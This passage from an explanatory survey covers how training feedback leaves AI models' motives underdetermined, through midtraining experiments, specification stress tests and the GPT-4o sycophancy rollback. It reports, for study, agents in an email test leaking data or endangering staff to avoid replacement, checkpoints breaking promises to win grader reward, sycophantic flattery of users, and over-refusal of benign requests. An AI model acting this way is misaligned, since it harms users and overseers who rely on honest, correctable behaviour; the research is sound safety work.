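The documents gave reasons, but about half of them also contained worked cases, some of which probably showed a clerk choosing when the charter and profit conflict. Baines and colleagues tested how much the worked cases mattered on a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. With the usual charter documents, the model made the charter's choice 65% of the time. When they replaced the worked cases with general descriptions, the figure fell to 37%, compared with 22% for the control. Much of the effect therefore came from the worked cases, which served as extra demonstrations, some of which could distinguish between the motives.

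More midtraining strengthened the effect up to a point. For Gemma 3 12B, the share of charter choices rose from 18% with 1 million tokens to 65% with 50 million. For GLM-4.5-Air, it was 90% with 190 million tokens and 89% with a billion.

### What models learn without guidance

The control version of GLM-4.5-Air, which was trained on the ambiguous examples without relevant documents, favoured profit over the charter by 55% to 37%. This preference was not stable, since a control trained with an earlier recipe favoured the charter by 53% to 40%. Smaller models leaned further towards profit. Controls based on Gemma 3 12B chose profit 62% to 74% of the time, and those based on Gemma 3 27B chose it 47% to 66% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter version chose profit about 80% of the time whichever documents it had trained on.

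The four controls based on the 27-billion-parameter model differed mainly in how much unrelated text they were trained on, yet their charter choices ranged from 26% to 43%. Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once, so a difference of ten or fifteen points between two models could be chance, but the gap between 90% and 5% is far too large to be.

Neither motive is obviously easier to learn. Finding the most profitable crew means adding up several charges for every bid, while following the charter means checking a list of conditions in order. Baines and colleagues expected pretraining to give models some tendency towards profit, so they included controls. The control's split of 55% to 37% suggests that it had not settled on either motive, since a model with one motive would make the same kind of choice nearly every time. It may have learned some mixture of the two.

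Models show a stronger default when one of the candidate motives is superficial. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses choices between pairs of options, which makes its feedback closer to human comparisons, although a language model wrote the options and the user choosing between them is fictional. In one case, the user always prefers an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model being tested then has to predict whether the user would choose justice in formal language or avoiding harm in informal language.

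Nine language models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Explicitly telling them to go by the value raised the rate, but it stayed below 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Because the choices were given in the prompt, without any training, the result concerns how models interpret ambiguous preferences and not how fine-tuning resolves them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model will settle on the motive people would consider more important.

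### A few examples that separate the motives

Replacing 164 ambiguous examples with ones favouring profit cut how often the charter version chose the charter from 90% to 13%. Midtraining on a billion tokens gave little protection, with charter choices at 17%. After training on 164 charter examples, the profit version still chose profit slightly more often than the charter, by 46% to 38%, although Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions.

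They interpret this sensitivity as brittleness. It could also have arisen because the two motives no longer fitted the examples equally well. A policy that always maximises profit gets every example right, while one that always follows the charter gets the 164 profit examples wrong. The documents determined which motive prevailed when both fitted the examples equally well, and had much less influence once some examples fitted only the profit motive.

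If the 164 examples reflect what the developer wants, they are a remedy that needs little data. In the control, 164 charter examples raised charter choices from 37% to 77%, much as moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. If the examples are mistakes, the result is alarming, because few developers can be sure that less than 2% of their feedback is wrong. The errors would also have to favour the same motive to have this effect, since random errors would favour each motive about equally often.

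Talking to the model may not reveal the change. Baines and colleagues compared the charter version trained only on ambiguous examples with the one also trained on 164 profit examples. They asked multiple-choice questions about the charter, asked the models to explain how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas between following a rule and saving money. The two models gave nearly identical results, although one followed the charter in 90% of actual assignments and the other in 13%. Evidently, a model could know and endorse the charter under either policy. Only the assignments where the motives conflict distinguished the models, and a developer can test those only after thinking of both motives.

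Midtraining can also help with rules that the demonstrations never cover, though not reliably. Two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew appeared in the documents, but no fine-tuning example depended on them. Even when every example followed the charter, GLM-4.5-Air applied these two rules in only 53% of the cases that depended on them. The control, which was never trained on the charter's text, scored 19%, presumably because its choices sometimes matched the rules by accident. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

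### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

The documents had much less effect when reinforcement learning replaced imitation. Baines and colleagues rewarded a Gemma 4 model for correct assignments, again using only cases where the charter and profit agree. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter choices by 8 percentage points over the control, and both versions usually chose profit. Imitating the same assignments had produced a larger gap, which Baines and colleagues report as 34 points in their main comparison and 20 in their full results.

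They also trained a version that reasoned before answering. It often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases it could have seen only during midtraining, but still picked the cheapest crew. The documents had taught it about the charter but had not made it act on what it learned.

Other experiments have found that reinforcement learning can favour an unintended motive. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, so the model earned the same reward whether it answered correctly or always chose A. The trained model learned to choose by position.

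A more worrying pair of motives is doing what the developer intends and doing whatever the grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output during training. The two motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about the grader. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty, and another on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

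A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Sensitivity to the grader also tended to grow during the run in 14 coding tests about harmless style choices. The results changed comparatively little when Højmark and colleagues instead set the preferences of users and company leaders against each other.

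So the motive can shift during reinforcement learning even if nobody tries to influence it. But the two motives may not have fitted the training equally well. Graders make mistakes, and when they do, a model that pursues the grader's approval earns more reward than one that pursues the intended goal. The o3 result may therefore reflect feedback that favoured the wrong motive rather than feedback that fitted both equally well.

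### From invented tasks to harmful behaviour

Li and colleagues also tested whether midtraining can prevent serious misbehaviour. In their test, an AI agent handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. The agent can try to avoid being replaced by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The researchers wrote a spec explaining, among other things, why fear of being replaced leads to poor judgment, and trained two Qwen models on documents about the spec. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations showing the desired behaviour and the reasoning behind it. None of the conversations involved an agent with tools.

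| Model | Before this training | Conversations only | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are the share of tests in which the agent took a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, most of the improvement depended on the documents. For Qwen3, the conversations alone produced most of the improvement. With enough conversations, the two methods performed about equally well, and the agent took almost no harmful actions. The documents therefore helped most where the demonstrations left more undetermined.

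Baines and colleagues reproduced these results closely, then replaced 2% of the conversations with ones showing the opposite behaviour. Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, and reached 65% without them. With 20% opposing conversations, the version with the documents was as harmful as the original model. Qwen3 reached that point only at 80%.

The documents gave more protection here than in the crew assignments, possibly because of the other 98% of the examples. In the crew assignments, those examples were ambiguous, so only the 164 conflicting examples showed what to do when the motives conflict, and all of them contradicted the charter documents. Here, the other 98% demonstrated the behaviour that the documents recommended.

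A larger experiment found no lasting benefit. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave well, another trained on a similar amount about systems that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without safety training.

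On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. On five of seven chat tests, the version trained on good examples of AI behaviour and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same. The first was less likely to blackmail, but the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. All three versions had similar average scores on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

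OpenAI did not design the later training around two particular motives. Still, a model that would blackmail someone can do as well in mathematics as one that wouldn't, so this training did not determine which kind of model resulted, and the documents had little influence on that. These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways. Li and colleagues wrote documents about the temptation they tested, gave reasons for resisting it, and followed them with demonstrations of good behaviour. OpenAI used fictional scenarios and followed them with reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. No experiment has varied these things one at a time. OpenAI also notes that using different documents, using more of them, or starting earlier might have worked better.

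Midtraining can also limit where a model applies harmful behavior it learns in fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model on documents describing AI systems that behave unsafely only when an invented word is present. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with that word in every prompt. The fine-tuning examples fitted both "give dangerous advice" and "give dangerous advice when this word appears".

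When O'Brien and colleagues left the word out, the model gave dangerous advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. It still kept harmless habits from the fine-tuning, such as answering in German. But the method was unreliable in versions with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning could bring back the bad behaviour without the word. A simpler method, openly telling the model to give harmful advice in the fine-tuning prompts, reduced dangerous advice further.

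### Different checkpoints from the same pretraining run

Midtraining is meant to change the starting point for fine-tuning, but that starting point also changes during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish saved versions from throughout pretraining. Several of the tests use ambiguous examples in the prompt. In one, the answers to the first three arithmetic problems are 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth problem is 68 − 60. The model answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the arithmetic.

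The 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time on this kind of test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple ways of solving a problem compete with general ones for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training text may determine which kind the model uses.

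Fine-tuning also affected checkpoints differently. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When Wen and colleagues applied this training to a series of OLMo 3 checkpoints from pretraining, some became more inclined to choose harmful answers and others slightly less, and the direction changed repeatedly from earlier to later checkpoints. The insecure code fitted both a narrow lesson about programming and a broad one about behaving badly, and which one a model learned depended on when in pretraining its checkpoint was saved.

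They then chose one checkpoint that had done well on their simple tests and a later one that had done badly, and gave both the same general fine-tuning. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for resisting an attack in which someone supplies the opening words of a harmful answer, while the later one scored 21%. They selected the two for their contrasting results, so two checkpoints picked at random would probably differ less. The earlier checkpoint also resisted this attack better than the final pretrained model. Developers who fine-tune only the final checkpoint may therefore miss one that generalises better from the same feedback.

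## What released models and release decisions show

Few researchers outside the large companies can retrain a leading model, but anyone can compare the models those companies release. Some companies have also described how they chose which version to release. Neither kind of evidence holds the human feedback fixed, as an experiment can, but both concern models that many people used.

### Twelve models and 300,000 conflicts between values

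*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. For each pair, language models wrote a user request that makes it hard to respect both values, and two variants in which the user already leans towards one of them. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers kept a varied set of over 300,000.

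In one scenario, an internet company that serves rich cities and poor rural areas is deciding whether to charge the poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale for each of the two values in a scenario, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and scored each model's response on both scales. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores for each value and used the larger figure as their measure of disagreement. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and the other six score 2. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range, so scores that reach this threshold must include two that are at least 3 points apart.

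At least two models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000 of these, some models favoured a value that others opposed. The researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict, so these counts don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

Some differences varied by company. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others, and OpenAI's models favoured efficiency. For other values, such as business effectiveness, there was no clear difference between companies, although one model could express the value 4.5 times as often as another. Responses also differed between models from the same company. After removing similar scenarios, the researchers still had 9,245 with high disagreement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 21,953 with high disagreement between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

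### Five models and one specification

OpenAI trains its models to follow a published document, the Model Spec. It was the only detailed public specification at the time, though Anthropic has since published one for Claude. Zhang and colleagues gave the full document to three models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged whether responses from OpenAI's five models complied with it. A response counted as compliant if at least two judges rated it compliant. The table covers 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

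| Scenarios | All five models comply | Some comply | None complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

All five models broke the specification about five times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. The share of scenarios in which all five failed rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. Five very different responses ought to include at least one that complies, so Zhang and colleagues take a failure by all five as a sign that the specification is at fault. They found direct contradictions in it. For example, it requires models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information. When a request could come from either a researcher or a criminal,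 any response breaks one of these instructions.

The 17.9% of scenarios in which all five models complied with the specification are more relevant to Rashomon sets. The models' responses differed strongly, and the specification gave no reason to prefer one to another. In one scenario, a user in danger wanted to build a weapon for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. Only refusing is less useful, but a developer who selected models by compliance alone would rate both responses equally.

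Agreement between the models didn't guarantee that they complied with the specification. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach because, under the specification, models should present any point of view on request. Models should also be factually accurate, so the refusal is easier to defend than this suggests. As in CoinRun, a developer who looked only for disagreement would have missed the case.

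The judges disagreed as well. Over 5,000 responses, Claude Sonnet 4 found fault with 48.1%, Gemini with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Two judges agreed on 72% of responses on average, but judges who flagged responses at random at these rates would already agree on about 52%. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain:

(72 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 0.42.

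A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The main result also depends on the choice of judges. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, all five models fail in 49.4% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, instead of 9.7%.

Most of these disputes came from different readings of the specification. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini rated the refusal as compliant because the specification lets a model push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as a breach because the specification allows users to have their own material transformed.

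Newer judges have the same difficulty. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real chatbot conversations for harmful content according to one detailed document, and 191 disagreements remained. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that most of the cases were ambiguous. The models cited different provisions, all of them real, and a human could settle the case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Adding an instruction about how cautious to be didn't solve the problem, because the models interpreted it differently too. Developers often use language models to turn a specification into training feedback, so the choice of judge can determine a policy's behaviour where the specification is ambiguous.

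### Why the twelve models aren't a Rashomon set

The twelve models were not all trained on the same dataset. Four companies trained them with different methods, for different purposes, and released them between early 2024 and mid-2025. Even OpenAI's five models, which share a specification, differ in size and training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data, training procedures and gaps in the specification probably all contributed to the differences in the models' behavior. Separating these causes requires controlled experiments, such as those in which Christian and colleagues changed only the base model.

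Some differences came from outside the models' policies. Claude Opus 4 refused many more requests about biology, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology, than about other subjects, because Anthropic runs a separate classifier that blocks such requests. Sampling must have added noise too, since the disagreement score uses one response from each model and a model can respond differently to the same request on another try. The scoring may also be biased, because the values came from conversations with Claude and a Claude model did most of the judging.

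The conflicting responses were also not always equally good. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to support, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a clear failure of political neutrality. Breaking a rule that a model's developer would readily endorse is a different problem from resolving an open question differently from another model.

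Unlike the experiments on small reward models, the comparison covers twelve released models that had gone through the full training of a commercial product. Despite this training, and a long written specification for five of them, the models still resolved many conflicts between values differently. Zhang and colleagues write that the models seemed to take "arbitrary positions within the trade-off, rather than intentional or consistent" ones, but this is an impression from reading responses. Testing it would require several versions of one model trained on the same feedback, which only the developer has.

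### How OpenAI chose an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation in *The New York Times*. They report that engineers created many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried these on some of its users. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it every day.

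OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release. Results from offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including the results on behaviour. But none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users even when doing so is dishonest or against their interests. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In the trial, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

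OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good test results. It released the model based on the user trial, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the company's messaging system specifically to discuss HH's sycophancy.

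If the finalists performed about equally well on everything OpenAI measured but differed in sycophancy, they showed multiplicity in the broad sense that Ganesh and colleagues proposed. But neither account includes the finalists' scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the scores were or whether any rejected candidate was less sycophantic. The recipes also differed, so the candidates didn't all learn from identical feedback.

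The user trial was a poor way to choose between them, because it measured much the same thing that part of the training rewarded. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's user trials also count these ratings, along with direct comparisons and patterns of use. OpenAI believes that the added reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in training and again in the trial. In the example with three responses, this is like training one policy on r and another on r′, then comparing them with r′. The policy trained on r′ would win by 2.28 to 0.88, even if people wanted r.

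OpenAI faced a similar trade-off in choosing a replacement. It went back to a version from late March, called GG, which it described as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, but that OpenAI didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by returning to an even earlier version. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic.

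After the episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH, but the rule doesn't determine which model to release when several candidates pass. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the withdrawal, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". By the autumn, customers could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "quirky".

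### What developers publish about other candidates

Developers of open models sometimes publish scores for the alternatives. The developers of Olmo 3, the model whose pretraining checkpoints Wen and colleagues studied, ran midtraining twice for the version with 32 billion parameters. They then averaged the two sets of weights, number by number, to get a third model. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives benchmark scores for all three:

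| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science questions | Other multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 66.8 | 38.4 | 74.6 | 85.6 | 78.9 |
| Second run | 65.4 | 39.3 | 74.8 | 85.0 | 78.9 |
| Average of the two | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

Neither run was better overall, since the first did better in mathematics and the second in code. A developer choosing between them would have had to decide which mattered more. Averaging avoided that decision and gave a higher score in every column. The developers averaged again after teaching the model to handle long documents, using the last three checkpoints of a single run. The released version with 7 billion parameters came from a single midtraining run because early tests of averaging hadn't shown similar gains.

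These scores measure ability, so they don't show whether the two runs would have behaved differently after the same fine-tuning, or which run the average resembles. Wen and colleagues' results showed that close benchmark scores are weak evidence of similar behaviour.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a near-tie and explains how the developers broke it. They had already selected a checkpoint from late in training, though not the last one, and they compared it with 22 averages of various checkpoints on the same benchmarks. An average of all 13 checkpoints from the final stretch of training ranked best among the 22, and another that gave more weight to later checkpoints nearly tied with it. The developers kept the original checkpoint as their main model and published the other results "for transparency". Their stated principle was that alternatives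 don't replace the selected model by default. This rule makes the choice predictable, but it favors whichever checkpoint the developers happened to select first.

Companies with closed models mostly disclose the tests that a model must pass. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of the model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic ran before giving staff wide access to an early version. Anthropic also says it judges risk from several snapshots of a model, including the "production release candidates". The plural suggests there was more than one candidate. The account of the release process explains why Anthropic limited access to a few partners, but it gives no rule for picking a candidate.

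Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise reports results from the final snapshots unless it indicates otherwise, and its descriptions of training and evaluation don't explain why those snapshots were the final ones. It does report one comparison across a training run, in which Anthropic regularly asked the current checkpoint the same 41 questions about the model's values and circumstances. The answers of Mythos 5.1 settled early and stayed stable. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had moved between leaning yes and leaning no on a few questions, including whether Anthropic had the right to create it. On those questions, stopping training at a different point could have produced a model that leaned the other way.

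Companies also publish some of the bad behaviour of versions they didn't release. In notes on Anthropic's Claude 4 system card from May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison points to transcripts in which an earlier version of Claude Opus 4 tried to help a user find nuclear material on a simulated dark web. That version was a stage in the released model's development, where Anthropic can fix a fault by training the model further instead of switching to a rival candidate. Willison describes a second fault, in which Opus 4 had absorbed details from a published paper about AI deception and repeated them as if they applied to its own situation. Anthropic trained it on prompts from the paper, paired with responses based on the behaviour of an older model that the paper hadn't affected. This added feedback where the earlier feedback had left the behaviour open, and it removed most of the problem.

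## Arguments and survey evidence on whether the choice is arbitrary

Developers rarely say why they released one candidate rather than another that did about as well. People who call such a choice arbitrary may be making any of several complaints, and some can apply when others don't. Most of the debate concerns classifiers that help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. Some of its arguments also apply to a policy that talks with millions of people, but others depend on features that conversation lacks.

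### Four senses of "arbitrary"

A choice may be arbitrary because chance decided it, because nobody had a reason for it, because the people it affects couldn't have predicted it, or because nobody could justify it to them.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, separate the first two senses by calling a selection random if someone deliberately leaves it to chance, and arbitrary if it happens without thought, perhaps without anyone knowing there was a choice. A lottery for school places is random, but the school has a reason for holding it. A developer who trains one reward model with whatever seed the software supplies, and never considers what another seed would have produced, has chosen arbitrarily in their sense.

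The table applies all four senses to a random seed, a base model and a developer's taste. As an example of taste, suppose two policies tie on every test and a manager releases the one whose tone she prefers.

| | Did chance decide? | Was there no reason? | Could users not predict it? | Can nobody justify it to them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone tests the model | Usually not |
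| Base model | No, apart from its maker's own seed | A reason for the model, but none for the preferences that come with it | Yes, unless they know the base model and its leanings | Usually not |
| Developer's taste | No | No, though the reason may be thin | Depends on what the developer publishes | Depends on whether users could accept the reason |

The choice of base model is hard to classify. Ganesh and colleagues, who reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity, sort developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Their standard example of an arbitrary choice is the random seed. They consider it conventional to adopt a popular model without checking that it suits the task. Using a pretrained model because no other is available doesn't count as intentional, even if the developer knows what effect it will have. Ganesh and colleagues add that most real choices mix all three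 types.

A developer can have a reason for every decision and still be unable to justify the resulting behaviour to the people it affects. For example, a low price is a good reason to build on Llama, but it doesn't justify giving users a reward model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love". Using the same seed in every run doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the model reproducible without giving users a better explanation of why it behaves as it does.

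### One arbitrary decision, and the same one everywhere

According to Black and colleagues, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman hold that arbitrary algorithmic decisions are a problem only when they systematically exclude a person.

Suppose a lender rejects a good applicant because its model has picked up an irrelevant pattern in the data. "Arbitrary" here most plausibly means that the rule serves the lender's own purposes badly. But a lender doesn't owe it to anyone else to pursue its own purposes efficiently. It does owe applicants some things, such as keeping its promises and not rejecting them because of their race, and breaking those duties would be wrong even if the rule were good for business. An isolated arbitrary rejection breaks none of these duties, so it wrongs nobody.

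The second stage of the argument concerns scale. Suppose ten employers use equally good models, each with a 30% chance of rejecting a particular qualified applicant. If the models err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten employers use the same model, that chance is 30%, although her chance of rejection by any one employer hasn't changed. Being shut out of most jobs or most credit is a serious harm, and whoever causes it needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule doesn't provide. On this view, the problem is uniformity, and the remedy is to make decisions less uniform. Different vendors' models can also produce uniform decisions if they are trained on the same data.

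US credit law poses a problem for the first stage of the argument. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Black and colleagues interpret these laws as protecting applicants from arbitrary decisions, whether or not they could go to another lender. A defender of the argument can reply that explanations have other uses, such as exposing discrimination, letting people correct false records, and showing applicants what to change.

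Medicine is a harder case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) accepts that conflicting predictions may be negligible when little is at stake, and even useful for preventing systematic exclusion, but calls them a serious risk in clinical care. A patient whose tumour one model misses may never get a second scan, so it doesn't help that somebody else would decide differently. The natural reply is that the hospital wrongs the patient by neglecting its duty of care, not by being arbitrary. With this reply, the argument still holds, but an isolated arbitrary decision is tolerable only where the decider owes the person nothing that a better-considered choice would have provided.

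The first stage also leads to a definition of "arbitrary" as serving the chooser's aims badly. No member of a Rashomon set is arbitrary in this sense, because each serves those aims as well as any other model. In the example with three responses, r and r′ both fit the comparisons perfectly, so a developer who only wanted to fit the comparisons could pick either without making a mistake.

This is right, but a reason for choosing a model from the set isn't a reason for choosing r over r′, and a user who receives C two thirds of the time wants a reason for the second choice. The definition also depends on how fully the developer has stated its aims. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a good candidate only by the aims that OpenAI had tests for. When the list of aims is incomplete, some of the models that look equally good may be mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

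### Multiplicity as freedom to choose

Black and colleagues treat multiplicity as an opportunity as well as a problem. Among equally accurate models, some treat demographic groups more equally, some are easier to understand, and some rely less on facts that people can't change, which gives a rejected applicant a better chance of succeeding next time. A developer who looks only at accuracy may therefore give up fairness or clarity without gaining any accuracy.

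Under official guidance on the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may keep a practice that disadvantages a protected group only if it meets a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't reasonably meet as well. An equally accurate model with smaller disparities looks like such a means. Black, Koepke and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose an explicit duty to search for such models in housing, employment and credit. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued, in work that *Model Multiplicity* draws on, that adopting such a model takes nothing away from anyone, because no applicant was entitled to the model that happened to favour them.

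The same premise, that nobody is entitled to a favourable model, also works against the developer, because it implies that nobody has to accept an unfavourable one. The developer can no longer justify rejecting an applicant by saying the model was the most accurate if an equally accurate model would have approved them. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three US credit bureaus. If the bureaus had similar data and accuracy, much of that gap probably came from multiplicity.

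Their remedy is a "meta-rule", a written list of what a model must do besides being accurate, with a reason for each item. A lender's list might require that a model be 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and correctly approve good borrowers at nearly equal rates across groups. Developers should also record how much time and money they had for the search. If several models still pass, developers can combine them or draw one at random, but they must record why they chose that method. The model drawn may be the same one they would have released without a meta-rule. In that case, a person refused a loan is no better off, except that she has a stated procedure to contest.

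It is doubtful that extra criteria get rid of the problem. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites earlier findings that multiplicity is inevitable with finite data, and that extra selection requirements don't overcome it in deep learning, where networks have far more parameters than the data can determine.

Not all developers use this freedom well. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, used nine credit datasets to study calibration, a routine last step that adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. When equally good models were already well calibrated, this step could make them disagree more by shifting predictions near the cut-off between approval and refusal. Someone who wanted a particular outcome for an applicant could pick the version that produced it. Each step would be defensible by itself, and an audit of overall performance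 would not reveal a problem. A written meta-rule offers some protection, but very little if the developer writes it after seeing the candidate models.

There is reason to doubt that a model is "simpler at no cost" when the data come from human feedback. A developer who set r(C) to 0 for simplicity would get a policy that produces C about 0.5% of the time, for a reason unrelated to what people think of C. Fairness criteria, by contrast, add a new judgment about outcomes, but someone still has to make that judgment. The freedom that Black and colleagues describe therefore makes an accidental choice deliberate, but doesn't show who should make it.

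It is also unclear how much of this freedom will remain as models improve. Black and colleagues expect more accurate models to disagree more often, because greater complexity makes each model more sensitive to chance in training. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* instead found that conflicting predictions became rarer when larger capacity improved accuracy. These findings are compatible. Black and colleagues prove that classifiers must converge as they approach the best achievable accuracy, provided the cases are more predictable than coin flips, but real models may be far enough from that limit for complexity to matter more. The theorem covers only cases like those in the data, so it gives no reason to expect agreement about C.

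### Drawing lots

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for deliberate randomization. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a fairness-based reason why a particular person is owed a good. If two patients need the same kidney, have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way, they have equal claims to it. Giving it to one by rule overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome regards as the next best thing to receiving the kidney.

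Broome argues that if people with equal claims should get equal chances, it is hard to justify giving no chance to someone whose claim is only slightly weaker. Jain and colleagues draw two conditions from this: a stronger claim must bring a higher chance, and every claim above zero must bring some chance. A lottery that makes each person's chance proportional to their claim meets both. With one place and claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. Picking the person with the strongest claim gives chances of 100%, 0% and 0%, which breaks the second condition, and a lottery with equal chances breaks the first.

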